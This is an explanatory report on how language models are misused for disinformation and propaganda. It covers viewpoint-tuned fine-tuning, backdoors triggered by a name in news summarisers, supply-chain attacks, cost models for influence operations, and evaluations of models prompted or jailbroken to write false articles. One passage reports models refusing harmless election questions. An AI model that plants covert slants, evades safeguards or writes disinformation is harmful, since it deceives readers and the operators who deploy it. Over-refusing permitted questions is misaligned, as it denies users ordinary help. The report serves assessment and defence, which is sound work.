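# Misuse of language models for disinformation and viewpoint-tuned propaganda: assessing and detecting it

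## Three ways a language model can serve propaganda

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. People use these models to answer questions, draft letters and summarise documents, and some use them for propaganda. A propagandist can ask a model to write falsehoods. Someone can also alter a model so that it favours one political side in everything it writes, or only when a particular name or word appears in its input. These misuses deceive different people and leave traces in different places, and a test that catches one can miss the others completely.

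### Models, prompts and weights

A language model gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions fit a large body of text. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the model, run it in private and change it, and the developer can't monitor or stop its use.

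A prompt is the input a person gives the model, such as a question or an article to summarise. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model's operator places before every user's prompt, often hidden from the user. Changing it changes the answers everyone gets. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, and that Grok's system prompts have since become public.

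Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In a harmless demonstration in 2019, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that the model could write new ones for a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning can teach a model a political slant in the same way.

### Disinformation, propaganda and influence operations

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which tests models on many tasks, uses nearly the same definition. When the intent is absent or unknown, the usual word is misinformation, which Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, define as false or misleading information regardless of intent. Because the intent is that of the person who spreads a text, nobody can tell from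 a paragraph of model output alone whether it is disinformation.

Propaganda is slanted communication, true or false, meant to influence opinion. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) starts from the American Institute for Propaganda Analysis's 1938 description of it as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions". The survey distinguishes this from disinformation, which is false and spread with intent to harm. Propaganda can rest on true claims and even serve a good end. Intent to harm is the weaker criterion because it is harder to establish than intent to deceive. People who agree that a story is a deliberate lie may still disagree about whether it was meant to do harm.

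Propaganda can consist entirely of true statements. Suppose a news site runs a summariser, a program that uses a language model to reduce an article to three sentences. An article about the fictional Senator Vale reports that she won funding for a rural clinic and missed a third of her committee's meetings. Two sentences of the summary cover the missed meetings and one covers a rival's criticism, with no mention of the clinic. Every sentence is accurate, but if someone arranged this to lower the public's opinion of Vale, the summary is propaganda, though not disinformation. The distinction is not always clear. If Vale had missed the meetings because she was ill and the summary had left that out, its true sentences would have given readers a false belief about her diligence.

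An influence operation is an organised effort to shift a population's opinions or behaviour, often while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) counts only covert or deceptive efforts, whether or not their message is true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a recent example, the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts that operators very likely based in Russia promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Many of these were real academic work, some under the wrong author's name, but the operators hid who was publishing them and why.

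A second Russian front, exposed in October 2026, commissioned its own research. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), people in Latin America carried out the studies in good faith, apparently unaware of whom they worked for. Much of what the front published seems to have been their work. The same operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. A check for false statements or machine-written text might have caught those forgeries, but it would have missed much of what the front put out.

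### Senator Vale in three cases

Each case below deceives one or more of three parties: the reader, who reads the finished text; the user, who works with the model directly; and the operator, the organisation that runs the model, which here is the news site.

#### Someone asks for false stories

The model behind the summariser is also available to the public as a chatbot. A user asks the chatbot for several news reports about a bribe that Vale never took, then posts them under invented names. Nothing is wrong with the model's training or its standing instructions. The news site is not involved, and the user knows the stories are false, so only the people who read them are deceived.

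A journalist can detect the fault from the text by finding out whether the bribe happened. A company that hosts the model may also be able to detect it from the request, since it can examine what its customers type. OpenAI found operators of the Burke Institute campaign prompting in Russian and telling ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Its investigators had started with some social media posts, and the inquiry then led them to the institute's website. If the operators had run an open-weight model on a private computer, no company would have had a record of their prompts.

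#### Someone tunes the model to favour a party

Now suppose the summariser favours Vale's party on every subject, from taxes to policing, because someone has fine-tuned the model or rewritten its system prompt. This is a viewpoint-tuned model, and it misleads users who expect a neutral summary. The news site that operates it knows about the tuning if it did the work itself, but may not know if a supplier did it before delivery.

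Large buyers routinely face this risk. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on how US federal agencies should buy language models, notes that agencies commonly get them through resellers and other intermediaries. It allows agencies to ask these vendors which system prompts, fine-tuning and filters they have added. It also tells developers not to build partisan judgements into a model on purpose, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. This exception is sensible because a political party that puts its name on its own summariser may be making propaganda, but it doesn't deceive anyone about the slant.

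A single summary will seldom reveal the tuning. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the term "covert political bias" for habits such as adding caveats to only one side's claims or examining one side's ideas more harshly. Each instance is defensible on its own, and the pattern appears only across many answers. Evaluators can therefore look for it by taking many stories, swapping the parties in each, and comparing the model's summaries of the two versions.

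Inspecting the training examples may not help either. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were written in dry academic prose, could be defended on the facts, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. Right-leaning answers nevertheless moved the model to the right on most of the other topics tested, including criminal justice, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The shift reached some everyday matters, such as holiday planning, but not every subject. Scores on a standard set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so an operator who checked only the model's competence would have seen no change. The main measurements relied on GPT-4.1 to grade the answers, which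 would be a reason for doubt, but the effect also appeared in tests that used no AI judge.

#### Someone plants a slant that appears only with her name

In the last case, the summariser treats articles fairly unless they mention Vale, and then it slants the summary against her. Her name is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) built summarisers like this in *Spinning Language Models* and named the technique model spinning. The summaries stay fluent and on topic, and only their slant changes.

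An adversary could run such a model directly and post its output, which would deceive only the readers. The more troubling possibility is what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a supply-chain attack, in which someone corrupts a model or its training data and a news site adopts the model without knowing it is corrupted. The site then passes the model's deceptive output on to its users under its own trusted name.

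Ordinary quality checks are poor at finding this. If one article in a thousand mentions Vale, a random sample of 500 articles has about a 61% chance of not mentioning her, and one unfair summary among 500 would hardly change the average score. A tester can expose the fault by replacing Vale's name with another senator's in articles about her and comparing the two sets of summaries, but the tester must already suspect that her name matters.

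The evidence is much stronger for some of the three cases than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records confirmed use of AI in real influence operations, mostly to produce content. It also says that the practical feasibility of tampering with a model's development, which includes planting backdoors, "has not been established". An assessor can therefore reasonably spend less effort on hidden triggers, but it would be rash to spend none, because a well-hidden backdoor would also be missing from the public record.

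### From GPT-2 to the present

Concern about machine-written disinformation predates the models that justify it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misleading news articles and cheaper disinformation campaigns, although by its own estimate the model gave a reasonable sample only about half the time even on familiar topics. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest, including the weights, in November. By then Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, had found minimal evidence of misuse, but they warned that state-sponsored groups are hard to observe. The makers of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, released it with similar caution, and in 2021 researchers at Georgetown University tested GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on disinformation tasks. At the start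 of 2023 Goldstein and colleagues were still writing mainly about the future, in which they expected cheap text to draw more actors into propaganda, and this has since happened. Wei and colleagues describe models that produce fabricated articles and locally adapted stories within seconds, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, follows two and a half years of such reports from the company. Capable models are now in general use and can supply plenty of fluent text, but attention is still scarce. The Burke Institute's typical posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels tied to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

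### The order of an assessor's work

Anyone assessing these risks does best to write down who the adversary is, what they want, what they can access and what limits them before looking at the model. A rival's volunteer with a chatbot account and a supplier with access to the model's weights pose different threats to Senator Vale and call for different tests.

The assessor next tests whether the model will write usable false stories on request, and whether its ordinary answers lean to one side of a stated baseline. Neither result shows that anyone would change their mind, so measuring the effect on readers and users is a separate task. Goldstein and colleagues also treat these separately in their list of what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text has some effect on.

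Detection comes next, and it covers the text, the campaign and the trigger. A machine may or may not have written the text. The campaign may consist largely of human writing, as the Latin American case showed. To find the trigger, the assessor has to return to the opening statement of the threat. The defence that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose can reveal whether a model slants its output when a given name appears, but someone has to supply the names to test. Vale's name will be among them only if someone has already asked who would gain from turning readers against her.

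## Stating the threat: who the adversary is and what limits them

An assessment should start from a threat model, which is a description of the adversary. The first step in writing one is to ask who would gain from a campaign, for example one that turns readers against Senator Vale. A threat model for the misuse of language models for propaganda has five entries: the actor, the goal, the actor's access to the model, the channel to the audience, and the resource the actor most lacks. The last entry matters most when choosing a defence, because making a resource harder to get does little to hinder an adversary who has plenty of it.

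### The five entries

The entry for the actor should record what kind of organisation the adversary works in as well as whose side they are on. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) notes that private firms hired to run campaigns have good reason to adopt cheaper methods, but a government department that gains standing from the size of its staff may not. By one count that Musser cites, governments paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020. Goldstein and colleagues point out that politicians often aim covert propaganda at their own citizens, so the list of possible adversaries should include Vale's rivals at home as well as any foreign intelligence service.

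A campaign may try to persuade people, stir up those who already agree, or only distract, and its goal determines how good the text has to be. An adversary who wants to bury the news about Vale's clinic under other chatter can post half-coherent text, whereas one who wants her supporters to believe a story about a bribe has to make it hold up on a second reading. Clumsy text is also good enough to wear down people's trust in everything they read. Being exposed may even help a campaign with that goal, since people who learn of one fake may start to doubt genuine reports.

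The entry for access should record whether the adversary has a hosted account, open weights or a place in the supply chain, such as a job at the firm that prepares the news site's summariser. A provider can monitor and close only the hosted account, and screening customers is an imperfect way to keep adversaries from getting one. Goldstein and colleagues expected marketing firms that run covert campaigns to get accounts because these firms also have legitimate uses for them.

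The channel entry should cover what the attacker manipulates as well as the site where the posts appear. Wei and colleagues sort attacks by whether they manipulate the content, the social setting around it, or the evidence that people and programs use to check it. A lie about Vale could reach voters as an article, as fifty approving comments under somebody else's article, or as a web page planted for a fact-checking program to find.

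The last part of the threat statement is the adversary's scarcest resource, which could be money, fluent writers, convincing accounts, readers' attention or time before discovery. Goldstein and colleagues thought that limited resources, weak messages and early detection held existing campaigns back, and that language models might ease all three constraints.

### What Goldstein and colleagues predicted

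They arranged their predictions using Camille François's 2019 framework, which separates actors, behaviour and content. Actors are the people really behind a campaign. Behaviour means the techniques they use, such as automated accounts or paid clicks, and content is the material they spread. It helps to look at each separately because a campaign may fake only one of them, as when real activists use automated accounts or fake accounts promote a genuine article.

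Nearly three years later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika, a company that tracks online campaigns, compared these predictions with nine operations that they and other investigators had documented (*Cheap Tricks*, 2025).

| | Prediction, January 2023 | Documented operations, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds, and a bigger role for hired firms | Some outsourcing, and a blurred line between professionals and amateurs |
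| Behaviour | Larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and new tactics such as one-to-one chatbots | Faster and larger production, with automated posting to several platforms at once |
| Content | More persuasive messages, and fewer of the copied passages that give campaigns away | Mostly poor quality, often with bad grammar or obvious signs of AI |

The predictions about quantity did well, but those about quality did badly. However, investigators can study only the campaigns they find. If Goldstein and colleagues were right that models make propaganda harder to discover, the best-written campaigns would be missing from the record, and the content would look worse than it is. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also mention a proposal to add a "D", for distribution, to the framework. This would be sensible, because a campaign can have new actors, clever behaviour and fluent content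 without reaching anyone.

Goldstein and colleagues then identified four stages where a defender could step in, one for each thing a propagandist needs. The first is building the model, when developers can try to make its output easier to recognise or more faithful to the facts. The second is access, which providers can restrict. The third is distribution, which platforms can interfere with by sharing information with AI companies or requiring proof that an account belongs to a person. The fourth is the reader's beliefs, where schools and other institutions can teach people to judge what they see.

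They assessed each measure by whether it was technically possible, whether the necessary parties would cooperate, what harm it might do and how much it would help. The most effective measures tend to be the least practical. Removing all machine-written text from the internet would end the problem, but nobody can do it. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves little. Some measures could also backfire. Propaganda from a model that keeps strictly to the facts may be more persuasive, and such a model could still write the misleading summary of Vale's missed meetings without a factual error.

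Measures at the first two stages are also weakened if any capable developer does not adopt them, because an adversary can switch to that developer's model.

### When a model saves money

Musser, who also worked on the 2023 report, calculated what a propagandist gains from a model and what a watchful provider can take away. The calculation assumes that a person checks every draft before posting it. Writing a post by hand costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. If people review drafts α times as fast as they write posts, reviewing one draft costs w/(αL). Running the model adds a small charge per draft, IC. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so each finished post requires 1/p drafts on average. The model is therefore cheaper when

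(w/(αL) + IC) ÷ p < w/L

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a firm pays its writers $12 an hour and each writes 10 posts an hour, so a handwritten post costs $1.20. A reviewer on the same wage checks 40 model-written drafts an hour, at 30 cents each, and the model adds 2 cents per draft. If half the drafts are usable, the firm pays for two drafts per post, or 64 cents, and saves 56 cents. If only one in five is usable, a post costs $1.60 and the firm would do better to write by hand. It breaks even when about 27% of the drafts are usable. Because the model's charge is small compared with wages, this threshold depends mainly on how much faster reviewing is than writing. Here reviewing is four times as fast, so a little over one draft in four must be usable.

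Musser's estimates rest on news reports about Russian operations, which implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser assumed that reviewing a draft was two to ten times as fast as writing a post. Across 10,000 random combinations of these figures, a propagandist broke even, on average, when 25% of the model's drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. At 75% usable, a propagandist would save about $3 million over ten million posts, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them by hand, though with a very wide interval, from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is realistic for a state. From Twitter's disclosures for late 2018 to 2021, Musser estimated that the accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than that.

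The break-even figure depends mostly on how fast propagandists review drafts. Nobody had measured that, so Musser used speeds from studies of programmers working with AI. Even so, the conclusion that models save money on text seems sound. In an earlier experiment that Musser cites, 16 of 18 propaganda articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, made the intended point. When today's models comply, probably well over 25% of their drafts are usable. Refusals count as unusable drafts, so training a model to refuse raises the propagandist's costs.

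Monitoring also raises the propagandist's costs, but not by much if the propagandist can switch to an open-weight model. Musser assumed that a propagandist loses between half an hour and two hours each time a provider catches them. If the only alternative is writing by hand, the provider would need about a 4% chance of catching each draft to make the propagandist give up on a fairly reliable model. But if an open-weight model is available, both models usually produce usable drafts, and the open one is nine-tenths as reliable as the hosted one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for two models that are closer in quality, but this doesn't fit the paper's own formula, so the lower figure is the better guide.

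An assessor rarely needs to consider a propaganda model secretly trained from scratch, even when the adversary is a state. Musser estimated that training one would cost $4.6 million and found that it would pay off only after roughly 410 million posts, because adapting an existing open model is so much cheaper.

These estimates leave out the cost of getting anyone to read the posts. Musser acknowledges that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it. Where that is true, saving about 30 cents a post does little to reduce the total cost of a campaign.

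### The dispute over distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that a shortage of text never held misinformation back. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumes very few. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, while a small, very active minority consumes most of the misinformation. They seek it out because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. They care less about any one story than about the broad narrative it supports, so existing material serves them well and more would add little.

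Better writing would not change much either, on this view, because most people would never see it. Reliable content is so much more common than misleading content that, to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. A message written for one person still has to reach that person, and Simon and colleagues regard the cost of reaching people as the bottleneck. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They also set aside as speculative the idea of chatbots that befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation.

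*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims in varied voices, adapt to people's responses as they come in, need very little human oversight and can work across platforms. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out actions such as opening an account or replying to a post.

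In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think this shows how cost, pace and slow learning limit an operation run by people. They argue that AI agents could map a community, join it, imitate its slang and stay for months. The agents could also try many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. Because their wording and posting times would vary, they could evade detectors that look for accounts behaving suspiciously alike.

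The swarm argument also responds to the point about demand. People form opinions partly by watching what their peers seem to think. Someone who would never look for a false story about Vale may still be swayed when a dozen apparently unconnected neighbours mention it. A swarm could then create demand for a claim that people weren't already seeking. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and expect them mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to verify where posts come from.

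*Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes computing power, rather than human labour, as the constraint on disinformation campaigns. Its main example is a group of AI agents that other researchers designed to investigate foreign manipulation. The example shows that agents can divide up that kind of investigation, but it can't show that a propagandist's agents would find an audience.

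Operators have now achieved something close to the labour savings described in the swarm argument. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of agents built on open Chinese models. According to US officials and security researchers, the agents opened fake accounts on several platforms by themselves and filled them with false posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards. The campaigns were crude, though, and automatic posting falls short of the adaptive, long-lived swarm that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe. A month later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations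 at scale. It distinguishes swarms from campaigns in which AI only helps with the content or people manage the fake personas centrally.

The evidence on audiences gives sceptics more support. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the AI-assisted campaigns in their review reached few real users. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) ran artificial campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded shifts in the simulated population's beliefs, but the experimenter had configured how those beliefs could change. Such simulations are useful for rehearsing a defence and seeing how exposure spreads, but they cannot show how real people would react.

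Simon and colleagues were probably right that attention limits an adversary and too confident about the cost of reaching people. Agents can do much of the work of running accounts, so staff numbers are no longer the limit. But agents can't give readers more time, and accounts that mostly follow one another have not found an audience.

The best way to decide between the two sides would be to measure what an operation spends to reach each real reader outside its own accounts. If text and accounts keep getting cheaper while that cost stays flat, or if operators with plenty of agents still pay for advertisements and influencers, distribution is still the limit. The swarm argument would be stronger if agent-run accounts attracted lasting, genuine followers without paid promotion, especially among people who had shown no interest in such material, and if their reach grew as they adapted. The cleanest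 comparison would follow one operator as it switched from human staff to agents on the same budget. Platforms would have to look for this evidence in random samples of accounts as well as in the networks they have already caught, because they would be most likely to miss a successful swarm.

### Three threat models for Senator Vale

The adversaries in this table are invented. A real assessor would need evidence for each entry and should mark the guesses as guesses.

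| | False stories on request | Summariser tuned to favour Vale's party | Slant triggered by Vale's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A volunteer for Vale's rival | A supplier that sympathises with Vale's party | A contractor in the pay of Vale's rival |
| Goal | Convince voters that she took a bribe | Move readers towards the party on every subject | Lower readers' opinion of her before an election |
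| Access | An ordinary account on a hosted chatbot | The model's weights, before delivery | The model's weights or training data, before delivery |
| Channel | Social media posts under invented names | The news site's summaries of all political stories | The news site's summaries of articles that mention her |
| Scarcest resource | Readers' attention, and accounts that people believe | Secrecy, since the slant is on show every day | Opportunity, since few articles mention her and the site may replace the model |

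The volunteer lacks readers, which is the shortage that Simon and colleagues describe. The chatbot can write the bribe story in seconds, but new accounts with no followers reach almost nobody. A platform that makes it hard to build up believable accounts therefore hinders this plan more than a chatbot that refuses to write the story. Switching to an open-weight model would not bring in more readers. If the volunteer obtains agents that can build a following by themselves, the entries for the channel and the scarcest resource both need rewriting.

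The supplier and the contractor avoid that shortage because the news site already has readers. Simon and colleagues are somewhat reassured that most people rely on mainstream outlets, but a slanted summariser at such an outlet would reach those people. The researchers also expect publishers' checks to catch many of AI's accidental errors, but someone who plants a slant deliberately will try to get it past those checks. Musser's cost analysis matters little here, since the adversary needs neither writers nor reviewers and the site pays to run the model.

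Both adversaries are still limited by how often the slant appears. The supplier's slant affects every political story, so it has many chances to sway readers and just as many to be noticed. The contractor's slant is harder to spot but can do harm only when Vale is in the news. Both adversaries act before the site publishes any summaries, so watching chatbot accounts or social media for suspicious activity would miss them. The site has its best chance of stopping either one when it chooses and tests the model.

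## Testing whether a model writes usable disinformation

A volunteer who wants a false story about Senator Vale needs a model that can write a convincing one and will do so when asked. A test has to measure skill and compliance separately, because a model may write well but refuse the request, or comply with every request but produce text that nobody would post. The distinction matters most when someone removes a model's safeguards, which raises its compliance but leaves its skill roughly unchanged.

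### What GPT-3 could write in 2021

Early tests mostly measured skill, since models of the time rarely refused anything. The best known is *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in 2021. They had six months of access to GPT-3, which OpenAI hadn't yet opened to the public, and tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. Throughout, people wrote the prompts, read the results, adjusted the prompts and kept the outputs they liked.

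GPT-3 was best at short messages. The researchers used the term "narrative reiteration" for writing many variations on one theme. Given a handful of tweets denying climate change, GPT-3 wrote many more with little help. Narrative seeding meant inventing material that could start a conspiracy theory. GPT-3 imitated the cryptic posts of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and its output mentioned an aide to Hillary Clinton who was not in the prompt, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). Narrative wedging meant writing messages to divide people by race or religion, or to push one group towards an action such as not voting. A person working with GPT-3 could get credible messages of this kind within minutes, though the output also contained stereotypes and racist language.

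These three verdicts seem to rest largely on the researchers' own reading of the text. Threatpost reported that the researchers could not ethically test whether the QAnon posts would appeal to the movement's followers.

Articles were harder for GPT-3. In the narrative elaboration task, it had to turn a headline into a story that matched the outlook of a particular newspaper, such as The New York Times or China's Global Times. The researchers judged the match with a classifier, a program that sorts articles by outlet, and GPT-3 scored only 52% for The New York Times. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, on a modest set of articles, and the results became far more consistent. Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers, said at an event covered by Breaking Defense that the training took half an hour. The finding still matters because it meant that a propagandist with a weak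 open model and a few examples could get more reliable copy, on a narrow task, than the strongest model of the day produced without fine-tuning. However, the classifier measured only whether an article resembled a newspaper's output, and a reader might have judged the articles more strictly.

Narrative manipulation meant rewriting a real story with a slant. The researchers gave GPT-3 five Associated Press articles and asked for versions strongly for or against their subject. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals. Georgetown students judged 20 of the rewritten articles, and Threatpost reported that at least one student believed 11 were authentic. One student's belief is weak evidence, and the researchers described this part of the study as small.

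The last task, narrative persuasion, was the only one that measured opinions. About 1,700 people answered survey questions on whether the United States should withdraw from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China. Some first read short arguments that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. After five such messages, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled, according to CSET. Breaking Defense reported from the researchers' talk that readers were 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. The study's own figure is the better guide, but judging the size of either effect requires knowing what share of the control group opposed sanctions. The researchers didn't know how long the change lasted.

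Because people selected the outputs, it is hard to use any of these results to measure the model alone. Longer texts were more likely to contain errors, and one article about a 2020 protest called the president "Mayor Trump" until a person caught the mistake. The finished articles don't show how many drafts the team discarded, but that number determines whether a propagandist would save money by using the model. The researchers still regarded their results as a low-end estimate, because a real adversary would have more resources and fewer scruples than a small academic team. The results can therefore overstate the model's own ability and still understate what an organised operation could do with it.

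In *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser (2021) estimated that using GPT-3 to produce posts equal to 1% of Twitter's daily volume would cost $65 million a year and require 350,000 accounts, each posting about once an hour. They thought defenders had little hope of recognising the posts by their wording but a better chance of spotting the accounts.

### Tests that count refusals

By 2023 some developers were training their models to refuse harmful requests, so testers began to count refusals. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) asked ten models for news articles supporting 20 false narratives about health, COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, US elections and regional affairs. For each narrative, each model generated three texts from the title alone and three from the title plus a paragraph of context, for a total of 1,200 texts.

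Two members of the team rated each of the 840 texts from the first seven models. They judged whether it was well written, whether it looked like a news article, whether it supported or denied the narrative, and how much it added plausible new arguments for or against the narrative. GPT-4 rated these texts too, along with those from three models the team added later. The researchers called a text dangerous if it was a well-formed article that supported the narrative with new arguments. This is a good definition for assessors to use, because a text meets it only if the model complied and wrote well.

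The models differed widely in how often they refused. Falcon, an open-weight model, refused 35 of 120 requests and added disclaimers to 11 other articles. ChatGPT refused 3 and added 12 disclaimers, although a trial run a few months earlier had set off its safeguards 25 times. Vicuna and the largest version of GPT-3 never refused, and both wrote convincing articles. Among three sizes of GPT-3, larger models wrote better and more readily supported the falsehood with their own arguments, some of which included invented names, events and statistics.

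The models contradicted well-known health hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, more often than regional ones. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the training data contained less text refuting the regional claims. If so, models may contradict a lie about a senator few journalists cover less often than they contradict a famous conspiracy theory.

Using GPT-4 as a judge saved labour but was unreliable on individual texts. It found 52 disclaimers in Falcon's output where people had found 11, and 17 refusals where people had found 35. Its averages followed the human ratings well enough to rank the models, so an automatic judge can help choose which models to examine more closely, but it should not supply the final count.

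*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) tests a whole campaign instead of single articles. Its test set, DisElect, has 2,200 prompts for British election disinformation, half about voting rules and dates and half about Members of Parliament. The prompts ask for a news article, a profile for a fake account, a post from that account about the news, and replies agreeing with the post. Of 13 models released between 2019 and 2024, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half.

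The researchers also counted incoherent answers and what they called soft refusals, where a model answers but writes something more neutral than the request, or opposed to it. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of these two kinds of answer. A test that counted only outright refusals would have rated those models as compliant, even though much of what they wrote was useless as disinformation.

DisElect includes 50 harmless questions about elections to show whether a model is refusing disinformation or avoiding politics. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of these as well as some malicious prompts. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused a fair number of the malicious prompts and none of the harmless ones, so a developer can evidently train a model to tell them apart. It is an exception to Williams and colleagues' conclusion that models which refuse malicious prompts generally refuse harmless ones as well. All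 three models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing voter, and when the target was a female or Labour politician rather than a male or Conservative one.

Williams and colleagues measured quality by asking 2,340 people in Britain to tell model-written items from human-written ones. At each of the four stages, a participant saw 15 items by one model and 15 by people, unlabelled and in random order. Participants judged Llama 3's items to be human 62% of the time and Gemini's 59%, in each case more often than the human-written items shown alongside. They mistook machine text about a false voting date in London for human writing less often than machine text about politicians. The human-written items came from another research team imitating propagandists, and professionals might have written more convincing ones. Participants also knew to look for machine text, whereas people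 scrolling through a news feed usually aren't looking for it.

### What has changed since 2024

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in circulation. In August 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's finding that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. If every other answer debunked the claim, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions they answered, the chatbots' error rate rose from 26% to 35%, so they did get worse, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

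The chatbots had also gained access to the web, which made some answers more accurate but amplified falsehoods in others, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Rates varied widely between chatbots. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini about 17%, while Perplexity went from a perfect score to repeating almost half of them within a year.

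NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of a little over 28% in January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but the claims change between audits, so a few easier ones could explain all of it. With only ten claims, a single one that every chatbot failed on would add ten percentage points to the average.

A more recent experiment, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), allows a comparison with ordinary web searches. Reporters and NewsGuard's researchers took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, and for each wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. Six chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start,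 analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion.

Google objected that many "failed" answers contained useful context, and that such questions are rare in normal use. The second objection is fair if the goal is to measure how often ordinary users are misled, but the first is weaker. When the reporters asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and raised its doubts only in the sixth paragraph, by which point many readers would have stopped. The chatbots still left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, so a person who switched from searching to asking a chatbot would have been better informed on average. The AI summaries above some search results did worse than the links.

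These audits mainly test what a chatbot tells people who ask about the news. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tested something closer to deliberate misuse. They sent eight models adversarial prompts, many disguised to get past safeguards, and recorded the percentage that drew a rule-breaking response. One of the eight, from Huihui AI, was an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

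| Model | Misinformation (% of prompts that succeeded) | Other harmful content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 0.25 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.25 | 3.75 |
| Mistral-Medium | 47.25 | 11.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25 | 3.5 |
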